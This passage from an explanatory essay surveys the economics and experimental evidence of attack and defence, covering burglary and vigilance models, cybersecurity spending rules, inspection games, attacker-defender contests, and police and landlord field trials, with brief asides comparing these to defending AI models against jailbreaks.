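Householders do underinvest in another way, because each ignores how a locked door also protects the neighbours by making burglary less profitable in general. In the town without a penalty, householders acting together would raise the failure rate to 89%. Attempts would fall to 44 and successful burglaries to 5, and the total cost would fall from 48 to 44. Vásquez's 2018 draft of the paper finds that this underinvestment holds in general, and compares the remedy to a neighbourhood watch or a subsidy for vigilance. The published paper adds that raising penalties may move vigilance further from the best level for society. When burglars' own costs count as social costs, as they do in part of the 2018 draft, it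 is less clear whether that level is above or below what householders choose.

### How much a firm should spend

A firm that holds other people's data faces a similar calculation, except that much of the loss may fall on its customers. In the Gordon-Loeb model, a firm starts with a probability *v* of a breach that would cost *L*, so its expected loss is *vL*. Spending *z* lowers the probability to *S*(*z*). The firm minimises *S*(*z*)*L* + *z*, so it spends until the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

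The 37% ceiling mentioned earlier is more exactly 1/*e* of *vL*. As Ebel and Mitra explain, it holds if *S* is log-convex. This condition means that each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before it. The 37% follows in a few steps:

1. Suppose the firm stops when a fraction *x* of the original risk remains. The expected loss is then *xvL*.
2. The last dollar saved one dollar, so it removed a share 1/(*xvL*) of the remaining risk.
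3. Every earlier dollar removed at least as large a share, so reducing the risk to *x* took at most *xvL* × ln(1/*x*) dollars.
4. This amount is largest when *x* = 1/*e*, where it equals *vL*/*e*.

Suppose a firm bears only 10% of an expected loss of $10 million, and its customers and others bear the rest. Its ceiling on security spending is $0.37 million, compared with $3.7 million if it bore the whole loss. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, extend the rule to losses that fall on outsiders. Counting those losses raises the most that a firm should spend, from society's point of view, by up to 37% of the outsiders' expected loss, or $3.3 million in this case.

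A firm may spend less than its ceiling, so the gap in actual spending can be larger or smaller than the gap between the ceilings. Suppose each million dollars of security removes about 24% of the remaining risk. A firm that bore the whole loss would spend $3.7 million. A firm that bore 10% would spend nothing, because its first dollar would save it only 27 cents. If security were ten times as effective per dollar, the firm that bore the whole loss would spend $1.2 million, and the one that bore 10% would spend $0.37 million. Even then, the smaller budget would leave an expected loss of $3.7 million, compared with $0.37 million under the larger one.

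The rule has exceptions. *Investing in Cybersecurity* cites examples by Willemson and Hausken in which the best spending exceeds 37% of the expected loss. This can happen when protection works only above a threshold of spending. Suppose a firm has an expected loss of $10 million, which it can remove entirely by replacing an old computer system for $9 million, and nothing cheaper would help. The firm should then spend 90% of the expected loss. Bono's model gives the Gordon-Loeb result when the attacker doesn't respond, but the defender's best level of spending rises if the attacker can invest in weakening the defences.

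The US president's Council of Economic Advisers argued in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) that externalities are one reason firms may rationally underinvest in cybersecurity.

Customers usually can't see what a firm spends on security, which makes it hard for them to correct this by choosing firms with better security. In *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a 2024 model from the Bank of Canada, firms underinvest for this reason. In the model, a regulator can set a minimum level of security or move losses from customers to firms, and either measure leads firms to invest the best amount achievable given what customers can't see.

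### Protection that moves the attack

*Multidefender Security Games* (Lou, Smith and Vorobeychik, 2015) formally models the problem Bono raised, in which protection sends attackers to a neighbour. It shows that defenders tend to spend too much if attackers can see who is protected.

In the simplest model, each of *n* defenders has one target. A defender loses *v* if its target is successfully attacked, and full protection costs *c*. Defenders can also protect their targets only part of the time. A single attacker sees how often each target is protected and attacks the least protected one.

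In one example, a burglar targets the least protected of ten shops. A burglary would cost the shop $10,000, and full protection costs $2,000. If each shop has a guard half the time, each pays $1,000 for protection and has a one in ten chance of being the target, so its expected loss from burglary is $500. A shop that raises its protection to 51% pays another $20 and sends the burglar elsewhere, so it saves about $480. The other nine have the same incentive. The only stable outcome is for every shop to have full protection, because a shop that cut back alone would become the target. Together the ten shops pay $20,000 to prevent one $10,000 burglary, and a hundred shops would pay $200,000 to prevent it.

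In general, everybody protects fully when *v* is at least *c*, although this is worthwhile for the group only when *v* is at least *nc*. Between those values, the group spends *nc*/*v* times as much as it would lose with no protection. Lou and colleagues also examine a more general model in which even a failed attack can hurt the defender. Defenders still overprotect, but the waste no longer grows without limit as their number rises.

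These shops have a large stake in avoiding the burglar but almost no effect on whether he burgles someone, so they put in a lot of effort and most of it is wasted. This result depends on the burglar seeing the guards before he chooses a shop. A hidden defence has the opposite effect, as in the 2018 draft's analysis of Lojack, a tracking device for stolen cars. Thieves can't tell which cars have it, so each owner who buys one makes car theft less attractive and helps owners who don't.

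An attack may also spread from one target to another, as a failure can in a power grid. Better protection of one target then lowers the risk that an attack will spread to other defenders, but makes them more likely to be attacked directly. Lou and colleagues simulated this on several networks, including real power grids. Where targets depended only weakly on each other, dividing control among more defenders led to more overinvestment. Where the dependence was strong, a moderate number of defenders underinvested significantly, but a large number could come close to the best outcome because the two effects roughly offset each other.

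### What the employer can see

A company that wants the right amount of protection still depends on its staff to provide it, and may not be able to see how hard they work. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, Buechel and Muehlheusser (2016) study an employer who sees how many offenders an inspector catches, but not the inspector's effort or the number of offences. Would-be offenders, however, have a good idea of their chances of being caught.

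In their main example, the inspector catches each offender with probability *p*, and the fine is *T*. The share of people who offend is 1 − *pT*, so the share whom the inspector catches is

*p*(1 − *pT*)

With a fine of 1 and a population of 100, an inspector who catches 30% of offenders faces 70 of them and catches 21. One who catches 70% faces 30 offenders and also catches 21. The employer can't tell these inspectors apart and has to pay them the same, so an inspector interested only in pay will choose to catch 30%, which is easier, even though it leaves more than twice as many offences.

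Catches reach their maximum of 25 when *p* is 50%. Above that, more effort produces fewer catches, because it deters people the inspector would otherwise have caught. No payment based on catches can get this inspector to raise *p* above 50%.

Doubling the fine still leaves 50 people offending, because the number of catches then peaks at a detection rate of 25% and the employer can get only half as much effort from the inspector as before. Under other assumptions about how much people gain from offending, a higher fine can increase the number of offences. As in the inspection game, the inspector makes less effort when the penalty for offenders is harsher. Here, though, offenders know how much effort the inspector makes, and the effort falls because the employer has limited information.

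Buechel and Muehlheusser find that bonuses for catches work differently on inspectors who strongly want to prevent offences. Suppose such an inspector already catches 70% of offenders. She can catch more people only by letting more people offend, so a bonus gives her a reason to ease off. If she went down to 50%, catches would rise from 21 to 25 and offences from 30 to 50, and her manager would see the extra catches as an improvement. Without a bonus, a very motivated inspector may do too much, for example by stamping out minor parking offences that cause less harm than the patrols cost.

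Rewards can also distort what work people do. *How Policing Incentives Affect Crime, Measurement, and Justice* (Adamson and Rentschler, 2021) models an officer who divides a fixed budget between patrolling, which interrupts thefts, and investigating, which identifies the right culprit. The officer earns a bonus for each crime that ends in a punishment and risks a reprimand for punishing an innocent person. As the bonus grows relative to the reprimand, the officer patrols more and investigates less. Theft falls at first because patrols interrupt more thieves. It rises again when investigations become so poor that honest people are about as likely to be punished as thieves, and so have less reason to stay honest. Meanwhile, the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police count as solved, can keep improving.

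Adamson and Rentschler give a real example from the Miami Herald. An officer told an internal inquiry ordered in 2014 that police had instructions to arrest black people with criminal records and pin unsolved burglaries on them. He said the aim was a 100% clearance rate for the city.

An AI company that judged its safeguard team by how many accounts it closed for misuse would have a similar measurement problem. The team might close few accounts because few users attempt jailbreaks or because it misses most of the attempts. Unlike most police chiefs, though, the company can pay people to attack the model and measure how long they take, as the AI Security Institute's testers did, which gives it direct evidence of how well the defences work.

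Whether defenders do too little or too much depends in these models on who bears the loss, what each party can see, and who moves first:

| Assumption | Defence compared with the best level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The inspector can't commit to a rate of checks | Too little | With few offences to find, checking stops being worthwhile before offending stops |
| The inspector commits first and profits from catches | Too little | Deterring everyone would end the rewards |
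| Burglars can't see vigilance before they choose a house | Too little, for householders as a group | Each householder ignores the benefit to neighbours |
| Outsiders bear most of the loss | Too little | The firm counts only its own share |
| Clients can't see a firm's security | Too little | Better security doesn't attract more clients |
| Attackers can see protection and choose the weakest target | Too much | Each defender pays to send the attack elsewhere |
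| Attacks spread between targets | Too little or too much | Protection reduces spread but diverts attacks |
| The employer pays for catches, and the inspector cares only about pay | Often too little | High and low effort can produce the same number of catches |
| The inspector strongly wants to prevent offences that do little harm | Too much | The inspector's own motives outweigh the cost of enforcement |

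## Laboratory experiments on attack, defence and inspection

In laboratory contests, defenders tend to spend slightly more than attackers, and attackers win about a third of the time. This is only weak evidence against the argument from asymmetric stakes in a case like a night guard facing a burglar, because the participants are defending their own money and there is no penalty for a failed attack. Experiments on inspection games are closer to the guard's situation.

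### The attacker-defender contest

De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, describe a game for two players who each start with the same amount of money, usually 10 units. Without communicating, each player decides how much to spend on the contest, and neither gets that money back. If the attacker spends more than the defender, he takes everything the defender has left. If he spends the same or less, both keep what they did not spend. Here are some examples:

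| Attacker spends | Defender spends | Attacker ends with | Defender ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 3 | 13 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The two players have equal monetary stakes. A defender who has spent 3 has 7 left to lose, and the attacker would gain the same 7 by winning. An attacker who fails loses only what he spent on the attack, so the game has no equivalent of the burglar's prison sentence.

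Neither side can afford to be predictable. The attacker wants to attack when the defence is low, and the defender wants to spend exactly as much as the attacker. De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2024), in *On Being Unpredictable and Winning*, give the equilibrium for players who care only about their average earnings. It works out as follows:

| Units spent | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
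| Attackers | 40% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 10% | 13% | 20% |
| Defenders | 10% | 11% | 13% | 14% | 17% | 20% | 15% |

The defender's percentages make the attacker indifferent between attacking and staying out. An attacker who spends 1 unit beats only a defender who has spent nothing. This happens 10% of the time and wins him 10 units, so on average he breaks even. Spending 2 units also beats a defender who has spent 1, which adds an 11% chance of winning 9 units, so he again breaks even.

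In this equilibrium, attackers spend 2.62 units on average and defenders 3.38, and attackers win 34% of contests. Although defenders win most contests, they end up with an average of only 4 of their original 10 units, because they spend on defence in most rounds and lose everything in about a third of all rounds. Attackers end up with an average of 10, the same as if they had never attacked.

### What people spend

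Real players spend much more than this. De Dreu and colleagues pooled nine experiments from their laboratory, with 650 participants in all. Romano, Gross and De Dreu ran the game online with 12,863 people in 51 countries for *Conflict misperceptions between citizens and foreigners across the globe* (2022).

| | Attack | Defence | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 2.62 | 3.38 | 0.8 |
| Nine laboratory experiments | 4.40 | 5.24 | 0.8 |
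| 51 countries | 5.36 | 5.44 | 0.1 |

De Dreu and Gross attribute the higher spending on defence to loss aversion, the tendency to dislike a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. The averages provide little support for this explanation. In the nine experiments, the difference between the roles is about what the equilibrium predicts for players with no loss aversion. In the 51 countries, it is about a tenth of that, and is statistically significant only because the number of decisions was so large. Attackers there exceeded the equilibrium by 2.7 units and defenders by 2.1, so if anything, the attackers tried unusually hard.

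The rules of the game similarly explain why attackers lose most contests. De Dreu and Gross report that defenders kept their money in 66.4% of contests, so attackers won 33.6%, almost exactly the equilibrium rate. De Dreu, Pliskin and colleagues (2021), in *Political games of attack and defence*, also note that theory and experiment agree, though they put attackers' success rate at about 30%. An experiment with different rules could give a different result.

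In many of the contests that attackers did not win, they had spent nothing, so these were not failed attacks. In the equilibrium, attackers stay out 40% of the time and win 57% of the contests they enter. In three experiments with 85 attackers and 85 defenders, De Dreu and Gross found that attackers were less likely than defenders to spend anything. When attackers did spend, they spent about as much as defenders, so their lower average spending came from staying out more often.

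### Effort that the stakes don't explain

A player who wants to maximise earnings should never spend more than 6 units in this game. Yet across the nine experiments, the share of decisions above 6 ranged from 17% to 50% for attackers and from 9% to 55% for defenders. Together, the two players wasted 46% of their money on the contest, compared with 30% in equilibrium. De Dreu and colleagues think some attackers want to win whatever it costs. Attackers whose spending varied more from round to round won more often but tended to earn less.

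Other influences seem to act mainly on attackers. In experiments that De Dreu and Gross review, people attacked more aggressively after mentally tiring tasks, and those who cared more about others attacked less. Neither fatigue nor concern for others affected defence. This may be because attacking is more optional than defending, so mood and conscience can influence it more.

How much people spend on attack and defence depends on who their opponent is, even when the money at stake is the same. In *The nasty neighbor effect in humans*, Romano, Gross and De Dreu (2024) found that people across 51 countries spent about 0.35 units more on attack and 0.28 more on defence against someone from their own country than against foreigners and strangers. They had expected people to fight less with compatriots. In a representative British sample of 401 people, the differences were 0.29 for attack and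 0.20 for defence. Among 552 people from several ethnic groups in Kenya, people spent more on defence against members of their own group, but not significantly more on attack. These effects are small, but they are larger than the difference between attack and defence in the 51-country averages.

Defenders also misjudge whom to fear. In the 2022 study, players knew only their opponent's country and got no feedback. They spent more on defence against people from richer countries and from countries that had fought more wars, but neither wealth nor past wars predicted how much a country's citizens spent on attack. People tended to defend less against citizens of countries that attacked more (a correlation of −0.44 across countries). These defenders misdirected their effort even though they could lose everything they had in the game, so a large personal stake may make people try harder without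 helping them identify the threat.

Feedback helps both defenders and attackers. De Dreu and Gross describe an experiment in which 35 pairs played 40 rounds together and saw the result of each round. Attackers tended to spend more when the defender had spent little over the previous three rounds, and the attackers who did this most consistently earned the most. Defenders spent more after heavier attacks.

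Attacks are still hard to predict. De Dreu and colleagues showed 200 people five rounds of real contests and paid them for correctly guessing what each player would spend in the sixth. They guessed wrong for 75% of attacks and 77% of defences, though their errors were larger for attacks. A random guess among the 11 possible amounts would be wrong 91% of the time, so the players were somewhat predictable.

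### Groups

Most guards work for an organisation, so the group version of the contest seems more relevant. Each member of an attacking or defending group decides how much of their own money to contribute. If the attackers contribute more in total than the defenders, they take what the defenders have left and share it equally. Otherwise everyone keeps the money they did not contribute.

Members of both groups are tempted to let others contribute, but attackers more so. If everyone starts with 10 units, an attacker who contributes nothing still has 10 if the attack fails, while a defender who contributes nothing loses everything if the defence fails, just like defenders who contributed all they had. Consistent with this, De Dreu and Gross report less free-riding in defending groups, and attacking groups won only about 25% of the time. Defenders also identified more strongly with their group,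 especially when the other side attacked heavily. Attacking groups made more use of punishment against members who held back, and the punishment reduced free-riding.

In *The Attack and Defense Games*, Sheremeta (2019) calls the ideas about free-riding and group identity interesting hypotheses that need more investigation. He also writes that nobody had studied punishment, leadership or communication in group contests of this kind. This claim seems too strong for punishment, given the experiment that De Dreu and Gross cite, but it may well be true of leadership and communication.

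Defending groups' advantage depends on all their members losing if the defence fails. Several commentaries published with De Dreu and Gross's article question whether this is typical. Dragos Simandan points out that defenders are rarely alike, and that an invasion may be catastrophic for one minority but much less so for everyone else. Amanda Ridley and Melanie Mirville give examples from animals. When an intruder challenges a group's dominant male, the females may not help him because they can breed with the winner. Agner Fog adds that a defending group has a free-rider problem whenever a member stands to lose more by fighting than his share of the loss it would prevent.

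A company's employees are often more like Ridley and Mirville's females than like the defenders in the experiment. If a burglary costs the owner $10,000 and the guard keeps his job and salary, they do not share a common fate. The group experiments therefore support only the claim that people defend a group well when its defeat would ruin each of them personally.

Joachim Hüffmeier and Jens Mazei object that groups may not find it so hard to organise an attack. They cite experiments with a version of the prisoner's dilemma that adds a safe third option, withdrawing. Groups that met only once chose to compete at least as often as they chose to withdraw. However, withdrawing is a rather different kind of defence, because it guarantees a middling result whatever the other group does.

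### Objections to the game

In the contest De Dreu and Gross use, an attacker who spends one unit more than the defender is guaranteed to win. The economist Subhasish Chowdhury notes in his commentary that many conflicts are more like the Tullock contest, a kind of lottery in which extra effort only improves the odds. He also doubts that participants in the simplest version of the game, where the only choice is whether to defend, see it as a choice about losses. They may defend because defending carries no risk.

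Chowdhury and his colleagues had already tested a lottery version in 2018. They controlled for attitudes to risk and still found higher spending on defence, which they attributed to loss aversion. This is better evidence for loss aversion than the averages above, because the equilibrium alone predicts a similar difference in those averages. It also means higher spending on defence does not depend on a rule that makes the outcome certain.

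The defender wins ties, which gives him a small advantage. In the equilibrium, both sides spend the same positive amount in nearly 10% of contests. If a coin toss decided those contests and nobody changed his behaviour, attackers would win 39% of the time instead of 34%. The 39% is only a rough estimate because players would adjust to the new rule, but attackers would probably still lose more often than they won.

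Timing is a more serious problem. In the laboratory, both players choose simultaneously, and the defender knows that an attack may come in any round. William Buckner and Luke Glowacki argue in their commentary that real attackers choose when and where to fight, which usually gives them the advantage. Ambush is the most common form of attack in many small-scale societies. They cite a study of 44 traditional societies in lowland South America, in which an attacker died in only 5 of 238 events that involved a death. The figure measures attackers' safety rather than whether they achieved their aims, but it fits poorly with the idea that attackers usually lose.

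Field data also support De Dreu and Gross. Only 25% of almost 1,500 military disputes between states ended in favour of the state that wanted to change the existing order, and fewer than 40% of hostile takeover bids succeeded. States and takeover targets usually know that they are in a dispute. A warehouse guard is more like the villagers, because a burglar can wait until the guard is asleep.

Experimenters also assign the roles of attacker and defender. Hannes Rusch and Robert Böhm observe that in wars and feuds, both sides often believe they are defending themselves, and most weapons can be used for attack or defence. This is a good reason for caution in applying the results to international politics. It matters less for burglary or jailbreaks, where there is little doubt about who is attacking.

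Sheremeta lists motives that could move behaviour away from the equilibrium, such as spite, regret, guilt and the pleasure of winning, and says more theory and experiments are needed to understand how they affect this game. De Dreu and Gross's later work addresses some of these questions. For example, De Dreu and colleagues report that giving people the hormone oxytocin reduced their spending on attack but not on defence.

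### Guarding someone else's money

Testing the argument about guards requires a different experiment. Participants would protect someone else's money, and the experimenter would vary the share of any loss that they bear, from all of it to none. The attacker's prize would stay the same. If guards who bore 5% of the loss defended much less than those who bore all of it, that would support the claim that a small personal stake weakens defence.

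None of the contests described above does this, and such experiments seem to be rare. In June 2022, De Dreu and colleagues searched for other attacker-defender experiments with at least five rounds and full feedback, and found none outside their own laboratory. They note that most work on these contests is theoretical. Their search had a different purpose and would have missed one-round experiments, so someone may have tried this.

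Contests between players with unequal amounts of money come closer to testing unequal stakes. A defender who starts with more money has more to lose, but he also has more to spend and is a more attractive target, so it is hard to isolate the effect of having more to lose. De Dreu and colleagues calculate the equilibrium for such contests. Fighting is most intense when the attacker has about a third less money than the defender. The attacker's chance of success hardly changes as his money increases from that level to two-thirds more than the defender's.

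The sums are also small. In the international experiments, a unit was worth one minute of the average wage in the participant's country, so a defender who lost everything lost ten minutes' pay. Although the experiments place the whole loss on the defender, they don't test what happens when that loss is large.

### Inspection experiments

In an inspection game, the inspector isn't protecting his own property. The experimenter sets how much he earns for catching an offender, and so can vary his stake directly. In equilibrium, as explained earlier, harsher penalties reduce inspection but not offending, and higher rewards for inspectors reduce offending without increasing inspection.

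Michał Krawczyk points out in his commentary on De Dreu and Gross that the attacker-defender contest has much the same structure as inspection games, so older experiments on inspection and similar games are relevant to both. He cites one by Goeree and colleagues (2003) in which the player in the attacker's position should, in equilibrium, choose the harmful option 53% of the time. Participants in that position chose it significantly less often, while those in the defender's position showed no such departure from equilibrium. Krawczyk says other experiments, including those on inspection, give rather mixed evidence on whether attackers are timid.

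Heiko Rauhut tested the prediction about penalties in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), an experiment with 196 subjects. Inspectors checked less when the punishment for offenders was harsher, as the equilibrium predicts. But offending fell too, the same pattern that Rauhut and Junker reported.

Inspectors who adjust too little would produce this result. In the warehouse example, doubling the penalty to $1,000 should halve the guard's checks to 10%. If he cuts them only to 15%, a theft loses the worker $50 on average, and fewer workers will steal. The guard relaxes when the penalty rises, as in the argument from asymmetric stakes, but not enough to cancel the deterrent.

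Rauhut's *Stronger Inspection Incentives, Less Crime?* (2015) varied the inspectors' incentives instead. When inspectors had more to gain, offending fell, as the equilibrium predicts, but inspectors also checked more often, which it does not predict. This result is more relevant than any of the attacker-defender contests to the premise that people work harder when they have more at stake, because the inspectors' own stake changed while the offenders' penalty stayed the same. However, the inspectors were rewarded for catching offenders, and people might respond differently to bearing a share of the loss when an offender gets away.

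In *Encouraging Compliance* (2014), Nosenzo and colleagues compared fines for people who break a rule with bonuses for people who keep it. Suppose the guard in the warehouse receives a fine *F* from each thief he catches and pays a bonus *B* to each honest worker he checks. As before, *k* is the cost of a check, *r* is what catching a thief is worth to him without the fine, and *s* is the share of workers who steal. Checking is just worthwhile when

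*s*(*r* + *F*) − (1 − *s*)*B* − *k* = 0

and therefore

*s* = (*k* + *B*) / (*r* + *F* + *B*)

With the earlier figures of $20 for *k* and $100 for *r*, a fine of $50 lowers the equilibrium rate of theft from 20% to 13%, and a bonus of $50 raises it to 47%. The bonus raises theft because it makes checking honest workers more expensive, so the guard is willing to check only if he expects to find many thieves.

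In the experiment, fines reduced rule-breaking. Bonuses for honest people lowered compliance much less than the equilibrium predicts. The result for fines is harder to apply to guards, because a fine that goes to the inspector gives the offender more to lose and the inspector more to gain, and either change could increase compliance.

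## Crime records and field trials: offenders and the people who guard against them

In the inspection experiments, harsher penalties reduced offending, but participants knew the exact penalty and knew they would receive it if they offended and were checked. Real burglars often don't know the likely sentence or their chance of capture, and how carefully they prepare seems to depend more on the target than on the sentence. Police, retailers and officials have sometimes raised the stakes for defenders such as landlords, cashiers and car makers. Defence usually improved, but in most of these cases something else changed at the same time.

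### Who plans a crime

CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reviewed studies of how criminals make decisions. Across 15 of them, the share of offenders who planned ranged from 14% to 87%. Part of this range must come from different definitions of planning, since some studies counted keeping watch for a few moments. Armed robbers planned for hours to months, and people who took captives planned for days at least.

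The argument from asymmetric stakes requires that offenders plan more when failure would hurt them more, which a high share of planners would not show by itself. CREST's findings are mostly about other influences on planning, the clearest being difficulty. Offenders plan more for complicated crimes and well-protected targets. For example, 32% of bank robbers said they had planned how to get past security measures, compared with 8% of armed robbers in general. Bank robbery may also bring a longer sentence, but a plan for getting past an alarm looks more like a response to the alarm than to the sentence.

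In a study of 30 carjackers, those who targeted other criminals planned more, probably because they expected resistance. Such victims seem unlikely to call the police, so the carjackers were presumably worried about injury rather than prison. This fits the premise that people work harder when they have more to lose, but the loss these carjackers feared was immediate and fairly likely.

Offenders who urgently need drugs or money plan less, although success is presumably worth more to them. This differs from the contest model, in which a larger prize always makes the attacker try harder.

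Robbers with more experience tend to plan more, although one study of thieves found the reverse. Offenders who work in groups, even in pairs, plan more than those who work alone. They check the target's security, find out how far away the nearest police station is and organise disguises. Many studies found that the same person planned some of his crimes but not others of the same type. He presumably faced much the same sentence each time, so the sentence can't explain the difference.

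Fear does not reliably make offenders more careful. Burglars, shoplifters and street robbers report feeling nervous and even physically sick. Some say that fear kept them alert, but the response that studies consistently found was taking drugs or alcohol.

Most offenders also thought capture unlikely. Fewer than 5% of commercial robbers rated their chance of capture in their last robbery as high or very high, and only 13% of burglars thought there was some chance of it. A lower perceived chance of capture reduces the burglar's stake. The burglar in the earlier example would pay $50,000 to stay out of prison, and his stake was $55,000 because failure meant certain prison. If he thinks that one failed burglary in fifty leads to prison, the expected penalty for failure is $1,000 and his stake is $6,000.

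These findings come mainly from prisoners, whose preparations had failed at least once. The few studies that compared them with offenders outside prison found that the prisoners thought less about risk, so the review may understate how much successful criminals plan. Only nine studies checked offenders' accounts against another source, and such accounts can be unreliable. For example, 88% of drug dealers claimed not to deal in front of cameras, yet they were 2.5 times as likely to sell on stretches of street that had cameras, though this may be because cameras are installed where dealers already work. None of the studies covered cybercrime, which is probably the missing crime most similar to jailbreaking.

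### Longer sentences and likelier capture

If offenders gave much weight to the consequences of failure, longer sentences should reduce crime. Doob and Webster (2003), in *Sentence Severity and Crime*, reviewed many studies of this effect and found that most of the evidence did not support it. The few studies that did had serious flaws. Doob and Webster accept that the justice system as a whole deters crime, but conclude that researchers should provisionally assume that differences in sentence severity have no effect.

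The criminologist Daniel Nagin is slightly less sweeping. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, argues that the certainty of apprehension deters crime more than the severity of what follows. He picks out five studies of the threat of prison as convincing, and two of them found an effect:

| Who faced the harsher threat | Result |
|---|---|
| Californians with two "strikes", who risked 25 years or more for a third | Arrest rates about 20% lower than for similar offenders with one strike |
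| Offenders in Richmond, Virginia, who risked longer federal sentences for gun crimes | No apparent deterrent effect |
| Offenders in Florida who turned 18 and came under adult courts | No detectable drop in offending |
| Young American men who reached the adult age for criminal law | Expected chance of jail for car theft rose by 5.2 percentage points, with no convincing change in behaviour |
| People with unpaid fines who faced a short but very likely jail term | Many more paid |

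These studies help show whether harsher penalties fail to reduce crime because offenders barely respond or because the people guarding against them relax, which crime totals can't show. In the inspection game, and sometimes in Vásquez's model of crime and vigilance, offenders fear the harsher penalty, but crime doesn't fall because guards or householders relax. A local burglar turning 18 gives householders no reason to relax, so the Florida result suggests that offenders themselves respond very little.

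The Californian result is better evidence for the burglar's half of the argument. A lower arrest rate could mean fewer crimes, more careful criminals or both. Still, it took the threat of at least 25 years in prison to produce a difference of about 20%. The people with unpaid fines also did more to avoid a penalty, and the threat of a short jail term was enough because they could expect it to be imposed.

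An extra year in prison makes so little difference partly because, for a burglar who puts his chance of capture at 2%, it adds only about a week to his expected time inside. He may also not know about it. The Office of Justice Programs, part of the US Department of Justice, notes that criminals know little about the sanctions for specific crimes. Nagin adds that arrest has consequences of its own, such as the reaction of family and friends, whatever sentence follows. The speed of punishment may matter too, and Tyler's (2024) review of the subject ranks it between certainty and severity.

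Offenders may still care about prison. Most of these studies compare one prison threat with a harsher one, while the argument compares a burglar who risks prison with a guard who doesn't. Nagin infers that adding to a short sentence deters more than adding to a long one. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 40*, part of a guide for police, plausibly explains why offenders say they worry more about capture than about punishment. They can reduce the risk of capture by being careful, but can do little about the punishment once caught. On this account, prison may well be why a burglar takes care, but doubling the sentence would not make him twice as careful.

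### Landlords who faced legal action

Criminologists use the word "guardian" for anyone whose presence or action can stop a crime, from a police officer to a landlord. A landlord whose tenant sells drugs may have little reason to act, because neighbours suffer much of the harm and an eviction costs him rent.

*Improving the Management of Rental Properties with Drug Problems* (Eck and Wartell, 1998) reports a randomised trial with landlords in this position. About half of the owners who answered the question said the rent at best covered their costs, and 72% said it was very or extremely important to keep every unit let all year. In over a quarter of cases, nobody had run a background check on the tenant.

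Between June and November 1993, the San Diego police took action against drug dealing at 121 rental properties, most often with a raid. Eck and Wartell then randomly assigned the properties to three groups and counted the crimes reported there over the next 30 months. The figures below adjust for earlier crime at each property.

| Group | Properties | What the owner received after the police action | Reported crimes per property |
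|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 42 | Nothing | 3.1 |
| Letter | 42 | News of the dealing, an offer of help and a warning of legal action | 2.7 |
| Meeting | 37 | A stronger warning, then a meeting and inspection with a detective and usually a building-code officer | 1.3 |

The letter warned that if dealing continued, the city could take the owner to court, close the property for up to a year and seek a fine of up to $25,000. Crime in this group was 13% lower than in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crime in the meeting group was 60% lower. Nearly half of that reduction came in the first six months, and the differences in later six-month periods were not individually significant.

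The owners who got only the letter knew about the dealing and what it could cost them, but this information and the higher stake on paper had no clear effect. The meeting may have worked because it made the threat believable and so raised the loss the owner expected. It may also have worked because the detective helped draw up a plan and checked that the owner carried it out, or because tenants saw a detective walking around the building. Money for better security is a less likely explanation, since nearly 40% of owners said they could not afford to spend anything on improvements. To isolate the effect of the stake, the police would have to give every owner the same visit and mention the fine to only half of them.

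If the meeting worked by making the threat believable, the landlords behaved much like Nagin's offenders, responding more to an official's presence than to a large fine that might never come.

Two years later, police in Oakland tried something similar with a wider range of properties, including shops and owner-occupied houses. Researchers randomly assigned 50 of 100 problem sites to a special unit called Beat Health and left the other 50 to ordinary patrols (Mazerolle, Roehl and Kadleck, 1998, *Controlling Social Disorder Using Civil Remedies*). Beat Health officers spoke to the owner at 35 of their sites and arranged inspections by city officials at 23. They also sent 22 warning letters, 13 of them citing a drug law with the same maximum fine as in San Diego. Problem tenants faced eviction at 19 sites. The city did not sue any of the owners during the year that the researchers followed the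 cases.

The results appear in the National Institute of Justice's *Controlling Drug and Disorder Problems* (1999). From the year before the programme to the year after it, calls to the police about drugs fell by nearly 7% per site under Beat Health and rose by nearly 55% under ordinary patrols. Mazerolle, Price and Roehl (2000), in *Civil Remedies and Drug Control*, report that the difference was statistically significant. There was no significant difference for violent crime, property crime or disorder. In the areas around residential sites, drug calls fell by 16% under Beat Health and rose by 5% under patrols, so the dealers do not seem to have just moved nearby.

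More arrests are unlikely to explain the difference, because the 531 arrests officers made around the 100 sites during the programme were split almost evenly between the two groups. But patrols gave extra attention to at least nine of the Beat Health sites, and owners got advice, training and support with evictions as well as threats. As in San Diego, the trial shows that pressure and help together can make owners better guardians, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the owners' higher stake.

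Some owners also had reasons not to act. At 10 of the 12 owner-occupied sites under Beat Health, the problem involved the owner's relatives, typically the children or grandchildren of an elderly person. In another of the unit's cases, the owner of a fast-food restaurant with drug dealing outside hired a security guard, and the place became quiet. Six months after the police closed the case, neighbours reported that the dealing had increased again. The owner had broken his promise to put up a camera and "no loitering" signs, and said that he and his staff had not reported the dealers because they feared retaliation. Like the Whole Foods employee, he perhaps stood to lose personally from a successful defence.

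Both trials relied heavily on what people told the police, and penalties for landlords can change what people report. Golestani (2022) studied local laws in 40 large American metropolitan areas that penalise owners when the authorities declare a property a nuisance. Some landlords respond by telling tenants not to call the emergency number. Golestani found that these laws made assault victims less likely to report crimes in their own homes, especially if they rented. Part of the 60% reduction in San Diego could therefore come from less reporting. The evidence from Oakland is better on this point because the researchers also sent trained observers to the streets, who saw fewer men selling drugs on the Beat Health blocks after the programme.

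### Cashiers and police officers

Cashiers at an electronics retailer in New Jersey are the closest case to a night guard, who, unlike a landlord, protects someone else's property. The company rewarded the cashiers for spotting forged or stolen credit cards, and according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, this helped to cut annual fraud losses by nearly $1 million. The reward directly raised their personal stake. They probably also took it as a sign that the company cared about fraud, and managers may well have explained what a forged card looks like. Without a comparison with similar shops, the share of the saving due to the reward is unknown. Money lost is a better measure than the number of bad cards caught, which would also rise if fraud did.

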